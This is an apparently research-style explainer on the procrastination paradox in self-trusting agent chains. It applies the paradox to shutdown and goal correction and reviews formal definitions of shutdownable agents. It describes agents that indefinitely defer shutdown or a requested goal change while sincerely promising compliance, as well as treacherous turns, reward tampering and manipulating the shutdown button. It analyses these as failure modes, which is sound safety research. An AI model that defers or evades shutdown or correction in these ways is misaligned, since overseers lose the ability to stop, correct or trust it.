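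But no ordinary whole numbers satisfy every equation on the list. If κ1 were 1,000, then κ1001 would be 0, leaving no whole number for κ1002. The equations are still consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of them, and a large enough value of κ1 will satisfy those. Weaver suggests thinking of κ1 as "some unspecified very large number" and calls the system "admittedly nonstandard". He doubts that the problem of delegated action, as currently posed, has any standard solution.

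Weaver's rule does not ensure that anyone presses the button. Let G be "somebody presses the button", and let waiting consist of switching on the next agent. Waiting is an action, so agent 1 knows that agent 2 will act even if all agent 2 does is wait. The four steps are valid here, and they permit every agent in the chain to wait. The agents have no general rule for inferring G from □G, so in a sense they never promised that anyone would press. Weaver's proposal gives the agents a consistent way to approve each other by requiring less than a guarantee that the goal will be reached.

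### Reflective oracles

Perhaps agents that work with probabilities can avoid these difficulties, since they don't need certainty about each other. One way to test this is with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that takes a program whose output is partly random and reports whether its probability of outputting 1 is above or below a given threshold. The programs can consult the oracle, even about themselves.

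Reflective oracles avoid contradiction because they may answer at random when a probability is exactly at the threshold. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output the opposite. If the program outputs 1 with probability ½, the oracle can give either answer with equal probability, and there is no contradiction.

Now suppose an endless series of agents faces the button. Each wants somebody to press it and doesn't care when. Let b(i) be the probability, according to the oracle, that agent i or a later agent presses it. Agent i decides as follows.

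- If b(i+1) is less than 1, agent i presses, because waiting would risk the button never being pressed.
- If b(i+1) is exactly 1, agent i may press or wait, because it expects the same result from both.

These rules force every b(i) to be 1. Suppose some b(i) were less than 1. A press by agent i+1 or a later agent also counts towards b(i), so b(i+1) is at most b(i) and must also be less than 1. But then agent i presses for certain, which makes b(i) equal to 1, contradicting the assumption.

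So the oracle has to report, at every step, that somebody is certain to press. But when every b(i) is 1, the rules don't require any particular agent to press. It is consistent for all of them to press, and also for none of them to. If none press, each b(i) depends only on b(i+1), and so on without end, so setting them all to 1 satisfies every equation. These agents have no theory that could be unsound, yet the gap is the same as in the version with proofs.

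The failure depends heavily on the agents' indifference to delay. If waiting reduced the value of a press to 0.9, an agent would press even if it were certain that a later agent would. One suggestion is therefore to allow only goals on which sufficiently late actions have little effect, and then to prove that agents with reflective oracles do well on those goals. This is discounting, or something close to it, and it has the same drawback.

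### Christiano's probabilistic logic

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) presented Christiano's logic, which assigns a probability to every sentence in a mathematical language, including sentences about those probabilities. Under its central rule, the outer reflection principle, if a sentence's probability is strictly between a and b, the logic assigns probability 1 to the statement that this probability lies between a and b. The logic can therefore specify its own probabilities to any degree of precision, but not exactly.

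Exact knowledge of its own probabilities would make the logic inconsistent. Suppose S is the sentence "the probability of S is less than 1". If S were true, the logic would assign it probability 1, which would make it false. S must therefore be false, and its probability must be exactly 1. Assigning probability 1 to a false sentence doesn't make the logic inconsistent, because it can't distinguish a probability of exactly 1 from one that is infinitesimally smaller.

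The proof that this logic is vulnerable to the procrastination paradox differs slightly from the one for reflective oracles, but in both cases an agent can be certain that the button will eventually be pressed when it never is. *Vingean Reflection* adds that, as far as its author knew, nobody had established whether the logic even overcomes the Löbian obstacle.

Probabilities are coherent if they fit together according to the usual laws. *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that no coherent assignment that obeys the outer reflection principle can give positive probability to the joint claim that it is coherent and that it obeys a version of that principle stated inside the logic. This rules out the hoped-for method of strengthening the logic, which was to start with a small positive probability for the claim and then condition on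 it.

A commenter on that post proposed weakening what the logic can prove about itself by a small margin, so that it could not prove that the probability of an eventual press is above, say, 0.99. Someone replied that they recalled Christiano having a proof against a general principle of this kind when the margin is small enough, but they could not remember the details and thought the proof might not cover this exact proposal. Another suggestion was to let the margin vary from sentence to sentence, but nobody in the discussion had a good rule for choosing it.

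### Tiling results for agents that use probabilities

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff write in their paper's abstract, posted in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, that finding a fundamental decision rule for self-modifying agents that use probabilities "remains open". LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page lists several later attempts, including a preliminary one at probabilistic tiling and a post on why tiling is hard for logical inductors, programs that gradually improve their probabilities for mathematical statements.

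Demski and colleagues have positive results for updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to take the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. The theory has two versions, and the difference matters for the button.

In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, deciding what it will do in every situation. Demski and colleagues assume that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. Both have the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

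An agent that chooses all its actions in advance should also press the button. It considers "never press" as a policy and can see that it is worth nothing, while "press at step 3" reaches the goal. But a realistic agent can't choose every action in advance. Demski and colleagues themselves find the result unsatisfying, because the agent never has to trust a decision it hasn't already made.

In the other version, the agent makes one decision at a time and is uncertain about its other decisions, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask an agent to choose between a red and a green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second try, and ask again. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red on the other try, it will choose red on this one too and get $5 instead of $10.

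Demski and colleagues prove that this agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself either, but their proof needs several assumptions. One is that each self-modification is limited to a single decision and cannot force further modifications. Another is, roughly, that the agent expects its own best choice in some other situation to be at least as good as the best available, even before it knows what that choice is. They admit that this assumption is strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

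These results don't rule out endless delay. They show that an agent has no strict preference for changing itself, but that is also true of an agent that waits at every step, certain that it will press the button at some other time. Such an agent expects to reach its goal whether or not it changes itself. The assumption about best choices doesn't obviously help, because it rules out expecting too little from a future decision but not expecting too much, which is the procrastinating agent's mistake.

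Demski and colleagues consider only decision problems in which the effects of self-modification eventually settle down, so their results don't cover one kind of endless postponement, infinite loops in which each change leads to another. The restriction doesn't apply to an agent that simply waits, because waiting isn't self-modification in their sense. They expect some limit on self-modification to remain even in more realistic theorems, at least for agents that learn. An agent can't learn whether an infinite chain of changes was a good idea, because it won't observe the consequences at any finite time.

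## If the task put off is shutdown, does the same argument go through?

The same argument works if the agent has to shut down eventually but has no deadline. The goal of Fallenstein and Soares's agent is for somebody to press a button at any time, and replacing the button press with shutdown takes one small change to the proof. Nobody seems to have published this argument about shutdown, so it is an inference from their result.

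### Stopping in place of pressing

Suppose an agent receives a shutdown request at step 0 from someone entitled to give it. The agent accepts the request as binding but treats it as open-ended, requiring it to stop at some time but not by any given date. At each step, the current version of the agent can stop or continue. If it continues, the next version has the same request and choice. The rule is to continue if there is a proof that some later version will stop, and otherwise to stop. Continuing on this ground is called deferral.

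In the button story, the next agent exists whether or not this one presses. A version that stops has no successor, so the statement to prove needs a condition in front of it. Let D(n) be the statement

if version n continues, then some version later than n stops

As before, version n uses the theory T(n), which proves that T(n+1) is sound. Version n continues if and only if T(n) proves D(n). T(n) proves D(n) as follows.

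1. Suppose version n continues. Then version n+1 runs, under the same request.
2. Version n+1 either stops or continues.
3. If it stops, then some version later than n stops.
4. If it continues, then T(n+1) proves D(n+1), because otherwise the rule would have made it stop. T(n+1) is sound, so D(n+1) is true. Since version n+1 continues, some version later than n+1 stops, and that version is also later than n.
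5. Some version later than n stops in both cases, so D(n) is true.

T(n) proves D(n), so version n continues. The same proof works for every n, so the agent runs forever even though it has accepted the request to shut down. D(n) is then false for every n, so the theories are unsound, as the theorem in Yudkowsky's note implies for any endless chain of this kind.

The paradox can still arise when the task is shutdown. It needs an endless chain of versions, and shutdown ends the chain only if some version stops, and that is in doubt. If a version did stop, all the earlier ones would have been right to rely on it. The proof covers only the case where version n continues, and in that case there is always a next version.

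Making shutdown the agent's default action doesn't help either. In Fallenstein and Soares's calculation, pressing the button was already the default, and an agent that trusted its successor's proofs still found doing nothing at least as good as pressing it. With shutdown as the default, the same calculation lets the agent keep running at every step, so it never shuts down.

### What makes deferral possible

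The argument applies to shutdown only if the requirement has no deadline, because then no step can prove the agent's expectation of a later shutdown false. A requirement to stop by step 100 is equivalent to never running after step 100, and Fallenstein's chain of sound theories can support "never" goals.

The choice also has to recur in the same form, though other parts of the agent's situation can change. Fallenstein and Soares put their agent in exactly the same situation at every step, but the proof of D(n) uses only three facts about version n+1: it has the request, it follows the rule, and its theory is sound. The agent could finish one project, start another, and move to new hardware between steps, and the proof would still work. A change that affected the choice itself, such as a battery that will soon run out, could make the proof fail.

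Finally, each version has to trust the next one's judgement. Weaver points out that when a successor may act for itself, the first agent must vouch for any judgement the successor might reach about which actions are allowed, not just for one it has examined. When an agent defers shutdown, the judgement is whether it is all right to continue.

Version n+1 must also inherit the request, and not every design ensures this. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) study a way of making an agent indifferent to its shutdown button by compensating it for whatever it would lose if someone pressed the button. They show that such an agent would not give up even a little to make the construction machinery it programs obey shutdown commands. An agent that knew its successors might ignore the request could not prove D(n), so the rule would make it stop. Deferral is therefore a risk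 mainly for agents whose designers have already found a way to make successors inherit a request.

### Permission and motive

The proof shows that continuing is compatible with the request, but it gives the agent no reason to continue, since stopping is compatible too. The agent continues only because the rule above, like the one in the button story, favours putting the task off.

In a more realistic agent, the preference could come from its other work. Suppose the agent assigns a value of 1,000,000 to stopping eventually and 1 to each further step of work. Stopping now is worth 1,000,000. Continuing is worth at least 1,000,001, because the agent is certain that a later version will stop, so it continues. Raising the value of stopping to a billion doesn't change its choice, since it expects to get the billion either way. It would continue even if its designers ranked compliance above everything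 else and counted the work only as a tie-breaker.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) states the motive in general terms. An agent that maximises expected reward will not choose immediate shutdown if continuing has a strictly higher value. That result uses the true value of continuing, but the deferring agent's estimate is wrong because it includes 1,000,000 for a shutdown that never happens.

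Researchers disagree about how many agents would have a motive to avoid shutdown. Soares and colleagues argue that almost any goal supplies one. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents that meet a few harmless-looking conditions will often interfere with their shutdown button, either to keep people from pressing it or to get it pressed, even when they lose something by doing so. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, responds to the general argument by saying that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences. Staying on might help with one goal and conflict with another, so the fact that it helps with one doesn't show that the agent will try to avoid shutdown overall.

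This reply has less force against deferral. An agent that gives great weight to people's wishes has a reason not to disable its shutdown button. It may have no such reason to avoid deferring, because it calculates that it can do another step of work and still honour the request. A slight preference for running is enough to make it defer, while resistance requires a preference strong enough to outweigh the request. An agent that also cared about stopping soon would have a reason to avoid every delay.

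### Leaving a correction to a better-informed successor

Shutdown is a crude form of correction. People who find a fault in an agent's goals will often want to change the goals and keep the agent running.

Consider an agent that schedules deliveries in a hospital and aims to make as many as possible. Its programmers ask it to adopt a new goal that prioritizes urgent deliveries. The agent accepts that it must adopt the new goal at some point, but it disputes their definition of "urgent" and expects later versions of itself to know more about the hospital. It reasons that the next version will either adopt the new goal or have a proof that a still later version will. It concludes that a better-informed version will make the change either way, so it can keep the old goal for now.

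If we replace "stops" with "adopts the new goal" and "continues" with "keeps the old goal", every step in the proof of D(n) still holds. So every version of the agent keeps the old goal, and the agent goes on sending linen ahead of blood because linen is quicker to deliver.

The motive for delay is easier to find here than with shutdown. Soares and colleagues observe that an agent pursuing one goal will usually rate a switch to another goal poorly, because it judges the switch by its current goal. The hospital agent also has a respectable reason to wait, since a later version may well be better at judging a disputed change, though it has no obvious advantage at stopping. The first few deferrals might even be wise, which makes the failure hard to detect because the programmers can't point to a particular deferral that was clearly a mistake.

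Trust in a better-informed successor is also harder to justify. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses an agent that designs a successor much more intelligent than itself. The successor will have to act in situations that the first agent can't understand, and serve goals that the successor may recognise as inconsistent. The first agent might reasonably conclude that it can't vouch for the successor's judgement.

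Losing this trust solves the problem for shutdown, provided that the agent stops by default. It may not solve the problem for correction, because an agent that can't prove anything about its successors will keep its current goal if that is its default. Blocking the argument for deferral therefore helps with correction only if the designers have also made accepting the correction the default.

### A sincere expectation that is false

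Suppose the operators ask version 5 whether it intends to honour the shutdown request. It replies that a later version will stop. Its theory proves this, and without such a proof it would stop immediately. The prediction is false, but it is sincere in the sense that the agent reports the same prediction it acts on.

A deceptive agent reports one prediction and acts on another. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that pursues its programmers' goals only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn". If the programmers could read this agent's reasoning, they would find a plan that contradicts its assurances. The deferring agent's reasoning would instead contain a valid proof that its assurance is true, but the proof would rest on a false assumption about its successors.

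Deferral also differs from refusal, in which an agent rejects the request or tries to stop people from making it. A deferring agent can keep its shutdown button working and pass the request on to every successor. It has a reason to do both, because its plan to comply depends on a later version receiving the request. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing how agents respond to shutdown orders, distinguishes agents that defer as a way of accepting the order from those that defer to gain time, but an agent in the paradox fits both descriptions.

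The agent can sincerely say that it will stop eventually, but not that it will have stopped by any particular step. Like the theories in the button story, its theory proves that some later version will stop and also, for each particular later version, that this version will continue. If the operators ask whether it will ever stop, it answers yes. If they ask whether it will have stopped by step 1,000 or by step 1,000,000, the truthful answer is no.

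None of these answers is a lie, and if the theory is consistent, no finite number of them contradict each other. Operators who ask only whether the agent will ever stop will be reassured. Operators who ask about date after date will get a warning, but not a conclusive one, because an agent that really was going to stop at step 2,000,000 would give the same answers for every earlier date.

### Requests that mean "now"

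One objection is that people who tell a machine to stop normally mean that it should stop now. *The shutdown problem*, an Effective Altruism Forum post with the same main title as Thornley's paper, describes a button whose signal makes the agent shut down immediately. Stopping at a later step doesn't meet that requirement, so the agent can't justify continuing by proving that a later version will stop. The objection therefore succeeds when the request is for immediate shutdown.

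But stopping immediately can be dangerous. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to shut down while it is constructing a building. If it stops controlling its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent may need to stay active for hours or days.

Software agents can have similar problems. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a program that starts a task when the agent stops sending it a regular signal. Somebody has to disable this task before stopping the agent, or the shutdown will start it. If the agent runs a service that must not be interrupted, a trusted replacement has to take over before the shutdown.

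A sensible request may therefore be to make things safe and then stop. The agent must stop as soon as things are safe, but the request sets no deadline for making them safe. Suppose the agent has to hand its service over to a replacement. Version n can prove, by the same argument as before, that a later version will carry out the handover, so it leaves the task to that version and keeps the service running. Every version does the same, so the handover never happens and the agent never reaches the point where it has to stop.

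So the word "now" removes the paradox only if it also covers the preparations. The procedure in *Safe AI Evaluation* instead avoids the problem by not leaving the preparations to the agent. The evaluation environment keeps its own records of the tasks each agent has started, scheduled or delegated, and the agents can't modify these records or the shutdown controls.

### Agents with a last step

No real agent runs forever, and the paradox disappears if the agent knows when its last step will be. Suppose it knows that its operators will retire it after step 10. A shutdown request arrives at step 1 and requires the agent to stop at some step from 1 to 10. The agent places a small value on each further step of work. We can work out what it will do by reasoning backward from step 10.

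- At step 10, there is no later version to rely on, so version 10 stops.
- At step 9, the agent can prove that version 10 will stop. The request will be satisfied whether or not version 9 stops, and continuing gets more work done, so version 9 continues.
- At step 8, the agent can prove that version 9 will continue and version 10 will stop, so version 8 continues.
- The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to step 1.

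The agent no longer puts off shutdown forever, but it waits until step 10, the last step allowed, which still defeats the purpose of the request. If the operators wanted the agent to stop because it was doing something harmful, it does the harmful thing nine more times. They were going to retire it after step 10 anyway, so the request shortens its run by only one step.

The fault lies in a requirement under which a stop at step 10 is no worse than a stop at step 1. The agent's logic is fine, since each version correctly expects a later one to stop. Their theories can all be sound, so a remedy for the paradox that gives the agent a sounder theory would not make it stop any earlier.

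Working back from the end like this is called backward induction. Thornley assumes that agents choose this way, and Thorstad, who sets out the assumption, notes that some authors reject it as a principle for choices over time. But version 1 will continue as long as it knows that some later version will stop, even if it can't do the full calculation to work out which.

An agent may also know that it won't last forever without knowing when it will end. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance after each step that the machine breaks down for good. If a breakdown counts as satisfying the request, the agent loses nothing by continuing. If it doesn't count, every delay puts compliance at risk. Let compliance be worth 1,000 and a step of work 1. Stopping now is worth 1,000, while working for one more step and then stopping is worth

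1 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 991

So the agent does better to stop now than to wait one step. If compliance were worth only 50, waiting one step would be worth 50.5, and the agent would do better to wait. Unlike in the endless case, the weight designers give to compliance matters here, because the agent is no longer certain of complying later.

### Learning from a record of deferrals

A person who has put off the same task a thousand times might begin to doubt that they will ever do it. An agent could keep a similar record, and it seems this should eventually make the agent less confident that it will ever do the task.

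The record of past delays can't weaken the agent's confidence that a later version will stop if that confidence comes from a proof. As in the button story, the agent's theory already implied everything in the record. Adding the record to the theory as new axioms doesn't help, because in ordinary logic a new axiom never makes an old theorem unprovable, so version 1,000 still has its proof that a later version will stop.

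An agent could instead predict its successors from experience. *Embedded Agency* points out that when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, its future self is just another part of the environment. If its earlier versions had repeatedly put off shutdown, such an agent might expect its later versions to do the same.

Even this may not be enough. Suppose the agent assumes that each version has the same unknown chance of stopping, and begins by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n deferrals, by the standard rules of probability, the chance that the next version stops is

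1/(n + 2)

After 1,000 deferrals this is about 0.1 per cent, which looks like a healthy loss of confidence. But the chance that none of the next k versions stops is

(n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

This approaches zero as k grows. The agent is still certain that some version of itself will stop eventually, and has only moved the expected date back. After 1,000 deferrals, it thinks there is an even chance that a version will stop within the next 1,001 steps, and after 2,000, within the next 2,001.

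The record can undermine the agent's confidence only if the agent initially thought it possible that no version would ever stop. Suppose it gave this possibility a probability of one half and otherwise reasoned as before. After n deferrals, the probability has risen to (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 99.9 per cent when n is 1,000. An agent that has proved that some version will stop gives this possibility a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

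Doubt would make the agent stop, but perhaps not soon. An agent might continue as long as it is at least 99 per cent confident that a later version will stop, and initially put the probability that no version ever stops at one in a million. On the same assumptions, its confidence falls below 99 per cent after about 10,000 deferrals, and it then stops. The earlier versions were therefore right that a later one would stop, and any that had foreseen this would have had a sound reason to continue.

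## Do formal definitions of a shutdownable agent say when it must stop?

Most formal definitions require the agent to stop at once, but usually because their models have no later step at which it could stop. The definitions were meant to exclude agents that interfere with the shutdown button, and an agent that puts off shutting down doesn't need to interfere with it.

In the phrase "stops when asked", "when" can mean "as soon as" or "if", and whether a deferring agent counts as shutdownable depends on which is meant. To find out which meaning a definition uses, we can check how it represents time, whether an agent that complies late would satisfy it, and what it requires of successors.

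### One chance to comply

Soares and colleagues use a model with only three steps. First, the agent takes an action. Next, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent observes which. Then the agent takes a second and last action.

The agent acts on a utility function U, which gives each possible course of events a score. The programmers supply two scores: U_N for the agent's normal work and U_S for how well it shuts down. A press switches the agent from one to the other:

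U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S if somebody presses it

In the simplest version, U_S is high if the final action is a shutdown and low otherwise. U must meet the four requirements of the shutdown problem (the agent stops after the button is pressed, doesn't prevent a press, doesn't cause one, and builds only obedient successors), plus a fifth, that the agent otherwise maximises U_N.

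None of these requirements includes a deadline, and in this model they don't need one. An agent that doesn't shut down with its final action never shuts down, so it can't comply late.

The question of timing comes back if we extend the model so that the agent can act many times after the button is pressed. If U_S is 10 when the agent shuts down at any step, stopping at step 100 is as good as stopping at step 1, so the agent can defer. If U_S instead adds a point for every step the agent spends switched off, the agent does best to stop at once. In the original model, the agent has only one final action and both rules reward using it to shut down, so the model doesn't determine which rule an agent should have.

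Raising the score for shutdown wouldn't make a deferring agent stop sooner, and it could do harm. If normal work is worth 10 and shutting down after the button is pressed is worth 16, the agent gains 6 by getting somebody to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. If shutting down is worth only 4, the agent gains 6 by preventing the press.

Soares and colleagues' compensation, which makes an agent indifferent to its button, is a correction f that they add to U_S after a press:

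f = (expected U_N without a press) − (expected U_S after a press)

In a longer model, a correction fixed when the button is pressed would add the same amount to the value of stopping now and of stopping later, so it would not affect the agent's choice between them.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) also model a single request and a single response. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. The chatbot holds a conversation, the user may then ask it to shut down, and it either closes the chat or opens a new window. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions.

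- **Obedience:** if the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they expect it to be better than letting the system continue.
- **Caution:** the expected value of shutting the system down is at least zero for the human, where zero is a neutral outcome.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the human can expect at least a neutral outcome. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient system shuts down. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So the human does at least as well on average as if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would be at least neutral on average.

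For longer runs, Carey and Everitt suggest defining a separate one-step problem at each step. Under this approach, an agent that receives a request at step 5 and stops at step 6 violates obedience at step 5. But the variable that records whether the system has shut down doesn't specify a time. A modeller could also use it to record whether the system ever shuts down, and late compliance would then satisfy obedience. Endless deferral would still violate obedience, which depends on what the system does rather than what it expects to do.

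This matters if the agent has to check its own obedience. One of the algorithms in *Human Control* maximises a reward subject to the three conditions. A deferring agent that took "shuts down" to mean "ever shuts down", and used its own theory to calculate the probability of shutting down, would wrongly conclude that it was obedient.

The caution condition helps with an agent that never finishes preparing to stop. Carey and Everitt include it because an agent could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would not request shutdown. If the condition has to hold at every step, an agent that runs a vital service and keeps postponing the handover to its replacement will probably violate it. But caution and vigilance both depend on the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who knew that function could build it into the agent and would have much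 less need for shutdown instructions.

### Instant shutdown and patient agents

Thornley's framework in *The shutdown problem* lets an agent take any number of steps before someone presses the shutdown button, but a press shuts it down immediately. His three theorems explain why an agent might try to influence whether anybody presses the button.

The first theorem is about an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The agent tries to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, and tries to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and has no aversion to tampering with the button apart from its consequences.

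The second theorem suggests that a useful agent will often have one of these preferences. It assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover 0 to 5 in either a short run or a long run. In runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run and so has a reason to influence the button.

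The third theorem is about patience. Write a run as a list of how much the agent achieves at each step, so that (6, 2, shutdown) means it achieves 6, then 2, and then shuts down because somebody presses the button. Now take a run

R = (a, i, b, j, c)

Here i and j are the amounts it achieves at two particular steps, and a, b and c stand for whatever it achieves before, between and after them. The agent is patient about this run if there are positive numbers e, k and l for which both of these hold:

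- It prefers (a, i − e, b, j + ke, c) to R, so it will give up e at the earlier step to gain ke at the later one.
- It prefers R to (a, i + e, b, j − le, c), so it won't take an extra e at the earlier step if this costs it le at the later one.

Compare R with the run

Q = (a, i, b, shutdown)

This is the same as R until somebody presses the button at the step where the agent would have achieved j. By completeness, there are three cases.

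1. The agent prefers R to Q. It also prefers (a, i − e, b, j + ke, c) to R, so it prefers that run to Q. It will therefore give up e at the earlier step to avoid the later shutdown.
2. The agent prefers Q to R. It also prefers R to (a, i + e, b, j − le, c), so it prefers Q to that run. It will therefore forgo an extra e at the earlier step to have somebody press the button later.
3. The agent is indifferent between R and Q. Both conclusions then follow.

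The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It also assumes that the agent cares only about when somebody presses the button and how much it achieves at each step. The more patient the agent, the smaller k and l can be, and the more it will sacrifice for the same later gain.

Even a modestly patient agent may sacrifice a lot to avoid shutdown. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 facts at step 1, and doesn't care whether it runs for an extra step in which it discovers nothing. It then prefers (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, shutdown), so it will give up 50 facts at step 1 to avoid being shut down at step 2.

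A deferring agent doesn't have to make this sacrifice, because it can leave the button alone and keep running after somebody presses it. Such an agent doesn't satisfy Thornley's definition, and his framework doesn't cover it. His theorems show why patient agents might want to keep running, but they apply only to agents that stop as soon as the button is pressed.

### What a request tells the agent

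Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. He adds an earlier stage at which a person may make a request, and argues that the request can change the agent's preferences in two ways. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so the agent may now prefer to stop. An agent that respects people's wishes will also care whether it tampered with the button after a request, which violates one of the theorem's conditions. He compares such an agent to his dog, which prefers to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

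Treating a shutdown request as a warning could also keep an agent from deferring. Suppose another step of work is worth 1 to the agent and a catastrophe is worth −1,000,000. If the agent concludes from the request that taking another step carries more than a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that stopping would avoid, it does better to stop now.

Thorstad's own version of the shutdown problem replaces the button with any shutdown request and applies to specified circumstances. Designers want agents that shut down when asked in those circumstances, don't try to prevent such requests, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He drops the requirement that agents never cause a request, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage a shutdown request.

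His version doesn't represent time or set a deadline. He is mainly concerned with cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. These cases suggest a deadline, since stopping after the catastrophe would be too late. But if we read "when requested" as "if requested", an agent that stopped late and still prevented the catastrophe could satisfy the definition.

Thorstad also criticises an argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in situations that training did not cover. They assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that would have performed optimally in training. When one of these functions favours shutdown in the new situation, they swap its reward for shutdown with its reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent discounts the future only slightly, the new function favours continuing. The more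 such states there are, the less likely the agent is to choose shutdown.

Thorstad replies that agents generalise from their training. An agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. An agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests may likewise honour them in new situations. But this prevents deferral only if the agent has learned to stop promptly, not just eventually.

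### No preference about how long to run

Another approach removes the agent's preference for longer runs. POST ("Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories") requires that an agent prefer one run to another only if both have the same length.

An agent that satisfies POST and still wants to do its job can't have complete preferences. Suppose it prefers a long run with 5 facts to a long run with 4. If it were exactly indifferent between each of these and a short run with 3 facts, it would also have to be indifferent between the two long runs. So for at least one of the long runs, it must have neither a preference nor exact indifference between that run and the short one. The second and third theorems assume completeness, so they don't apply to this agent.

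POST removes the agent's motive to put off stopping when each further step of work is worth a little to it. Stopping now and stopping one step later produce runs of different lengths, so the agent has no preference between them. But this means it doesn't prefer to stop now either, so it will continue if its rule is to continue unless it prefers to stop.

Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to satisfy POST. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could press a button that delayed the end of the game. The researchers measured each agent's usefulness by comparing the number of coins it collected with the best possible result for a game of the same length. They measured its neutrality by how evenly it spread its chances over the possible lengths:

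Neutrality = −Σ p(L) log₂ p(L)

Here p(L) is the probability that the game has length L, and the sum is over all possible lengths. If the game can last 2 steps or 5, neutrality is highest when each length has probability one half. The trained agents achieved nearly the best possible scores on both measures.

A neutral agent in this game chooses the longer run half the time. If there were no limit on run length, no policy would be ideal under the formula. An agent that is equally likely to choose each length from 1 to N scores log₂ N, and its average run lasts (N + 1)/2 steps. Increasing N always raises both the score and the average length. The experiments avoid this problem because their games have a finite number of steps.

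Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much. A longer run may let an agent do far more good, yet a neutral agent in the two-length game would choose the longer run only half the time, even if it could collect a thousand more coins that way. This is a serious drawback if nobody has asked the agent to stop, but after a shutdown request, its designers would want it to give up those coins every time.

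POST also does not prevent an agent from putting off a correction. A hospital delivery agent can run for the same length of time whether it keeps its old goal or adopts the new one, so it can satisfy POST and still prefer to keep the old goal.

### Shutdown as a rule of the game

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* begins with an impossibility result about agents that maximise a single stream of discounted rewards. The result concerns environments with three features. The agent earns nothing once it shuts down. It can tamper with its rewards, replacing them with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. It also earns a positive reward in some states that people consider catastrophic.

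Nayebi proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' demands in every such environment. In these environments, shutdown is worth 0, so the agent prefers any alternative with a positive value, and tampering is worth more than anything the agent can legitimately earn. The result depends on these features, so it doesn't show that all agents with a single reward resist shutdown.

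His alternative gives the agent five separate values, in this order of priority:

1. waiting for human approval
2. keeping the off switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing its task

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ to α₅. Waiting for approval scores 1, while acting without it scores −1, as does the agent switching itself off. Waiting therefore gains 2α₁. The most it can cost is 2α₃ for truthfulness, α₄ for irreversible effects, and 2Bα₅ for the task, where B is the largest size of the task score. Waiting never makes the off switch less usable, so α₂ doesn't appear. The agent always waits if

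α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

In the version with several rounds, the agent proposes an action in each round and waits for the human to reply "on" or "off". If the human replies "off", the game moves at once to a permanent shutdown state. The agent can't comply late, because the rules of the game carry out the shutdown without any decision by the agent.

The human can reply only if the agent waits. To postpone shutdown, the agent would have to act without asking, and it would lose points each round it did so. It couldn't recover those points by waiting in a later round. An agent rewarded only for eventually stopping would lose no points by postponing.

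Nayebi also suggests an optional penalty for late shutdown. A meter between 0 and 1 measures how much control the humans have lost, and riskier actions raise it faster. The penalty multiplies the value of shutdown by 1 minus the meter reading. If shutdown is worth 10 and the meter is at 0.2, the agent gets 8. But an agent that takes only actions rated as harmless would lose little or nothing by delaying. And if shutdown has a negative value, the formula makes late shutdown less bad.

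The guarantee for several rounds allows for errors in what the agent has learned and in how well it plans. The chance that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an irreversible effect in any of T rounds is at most the size of these errors, times a constant that depends on the weights, times

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.3, this sum is about 73,000 for 10 rounds and 12 billion for 20. These numbers don't mean that the agent is likely to fail, but they do mean that the guarantee is useful over many rounds only if the errors are extremely small. It gives no useful limit for an endless run.

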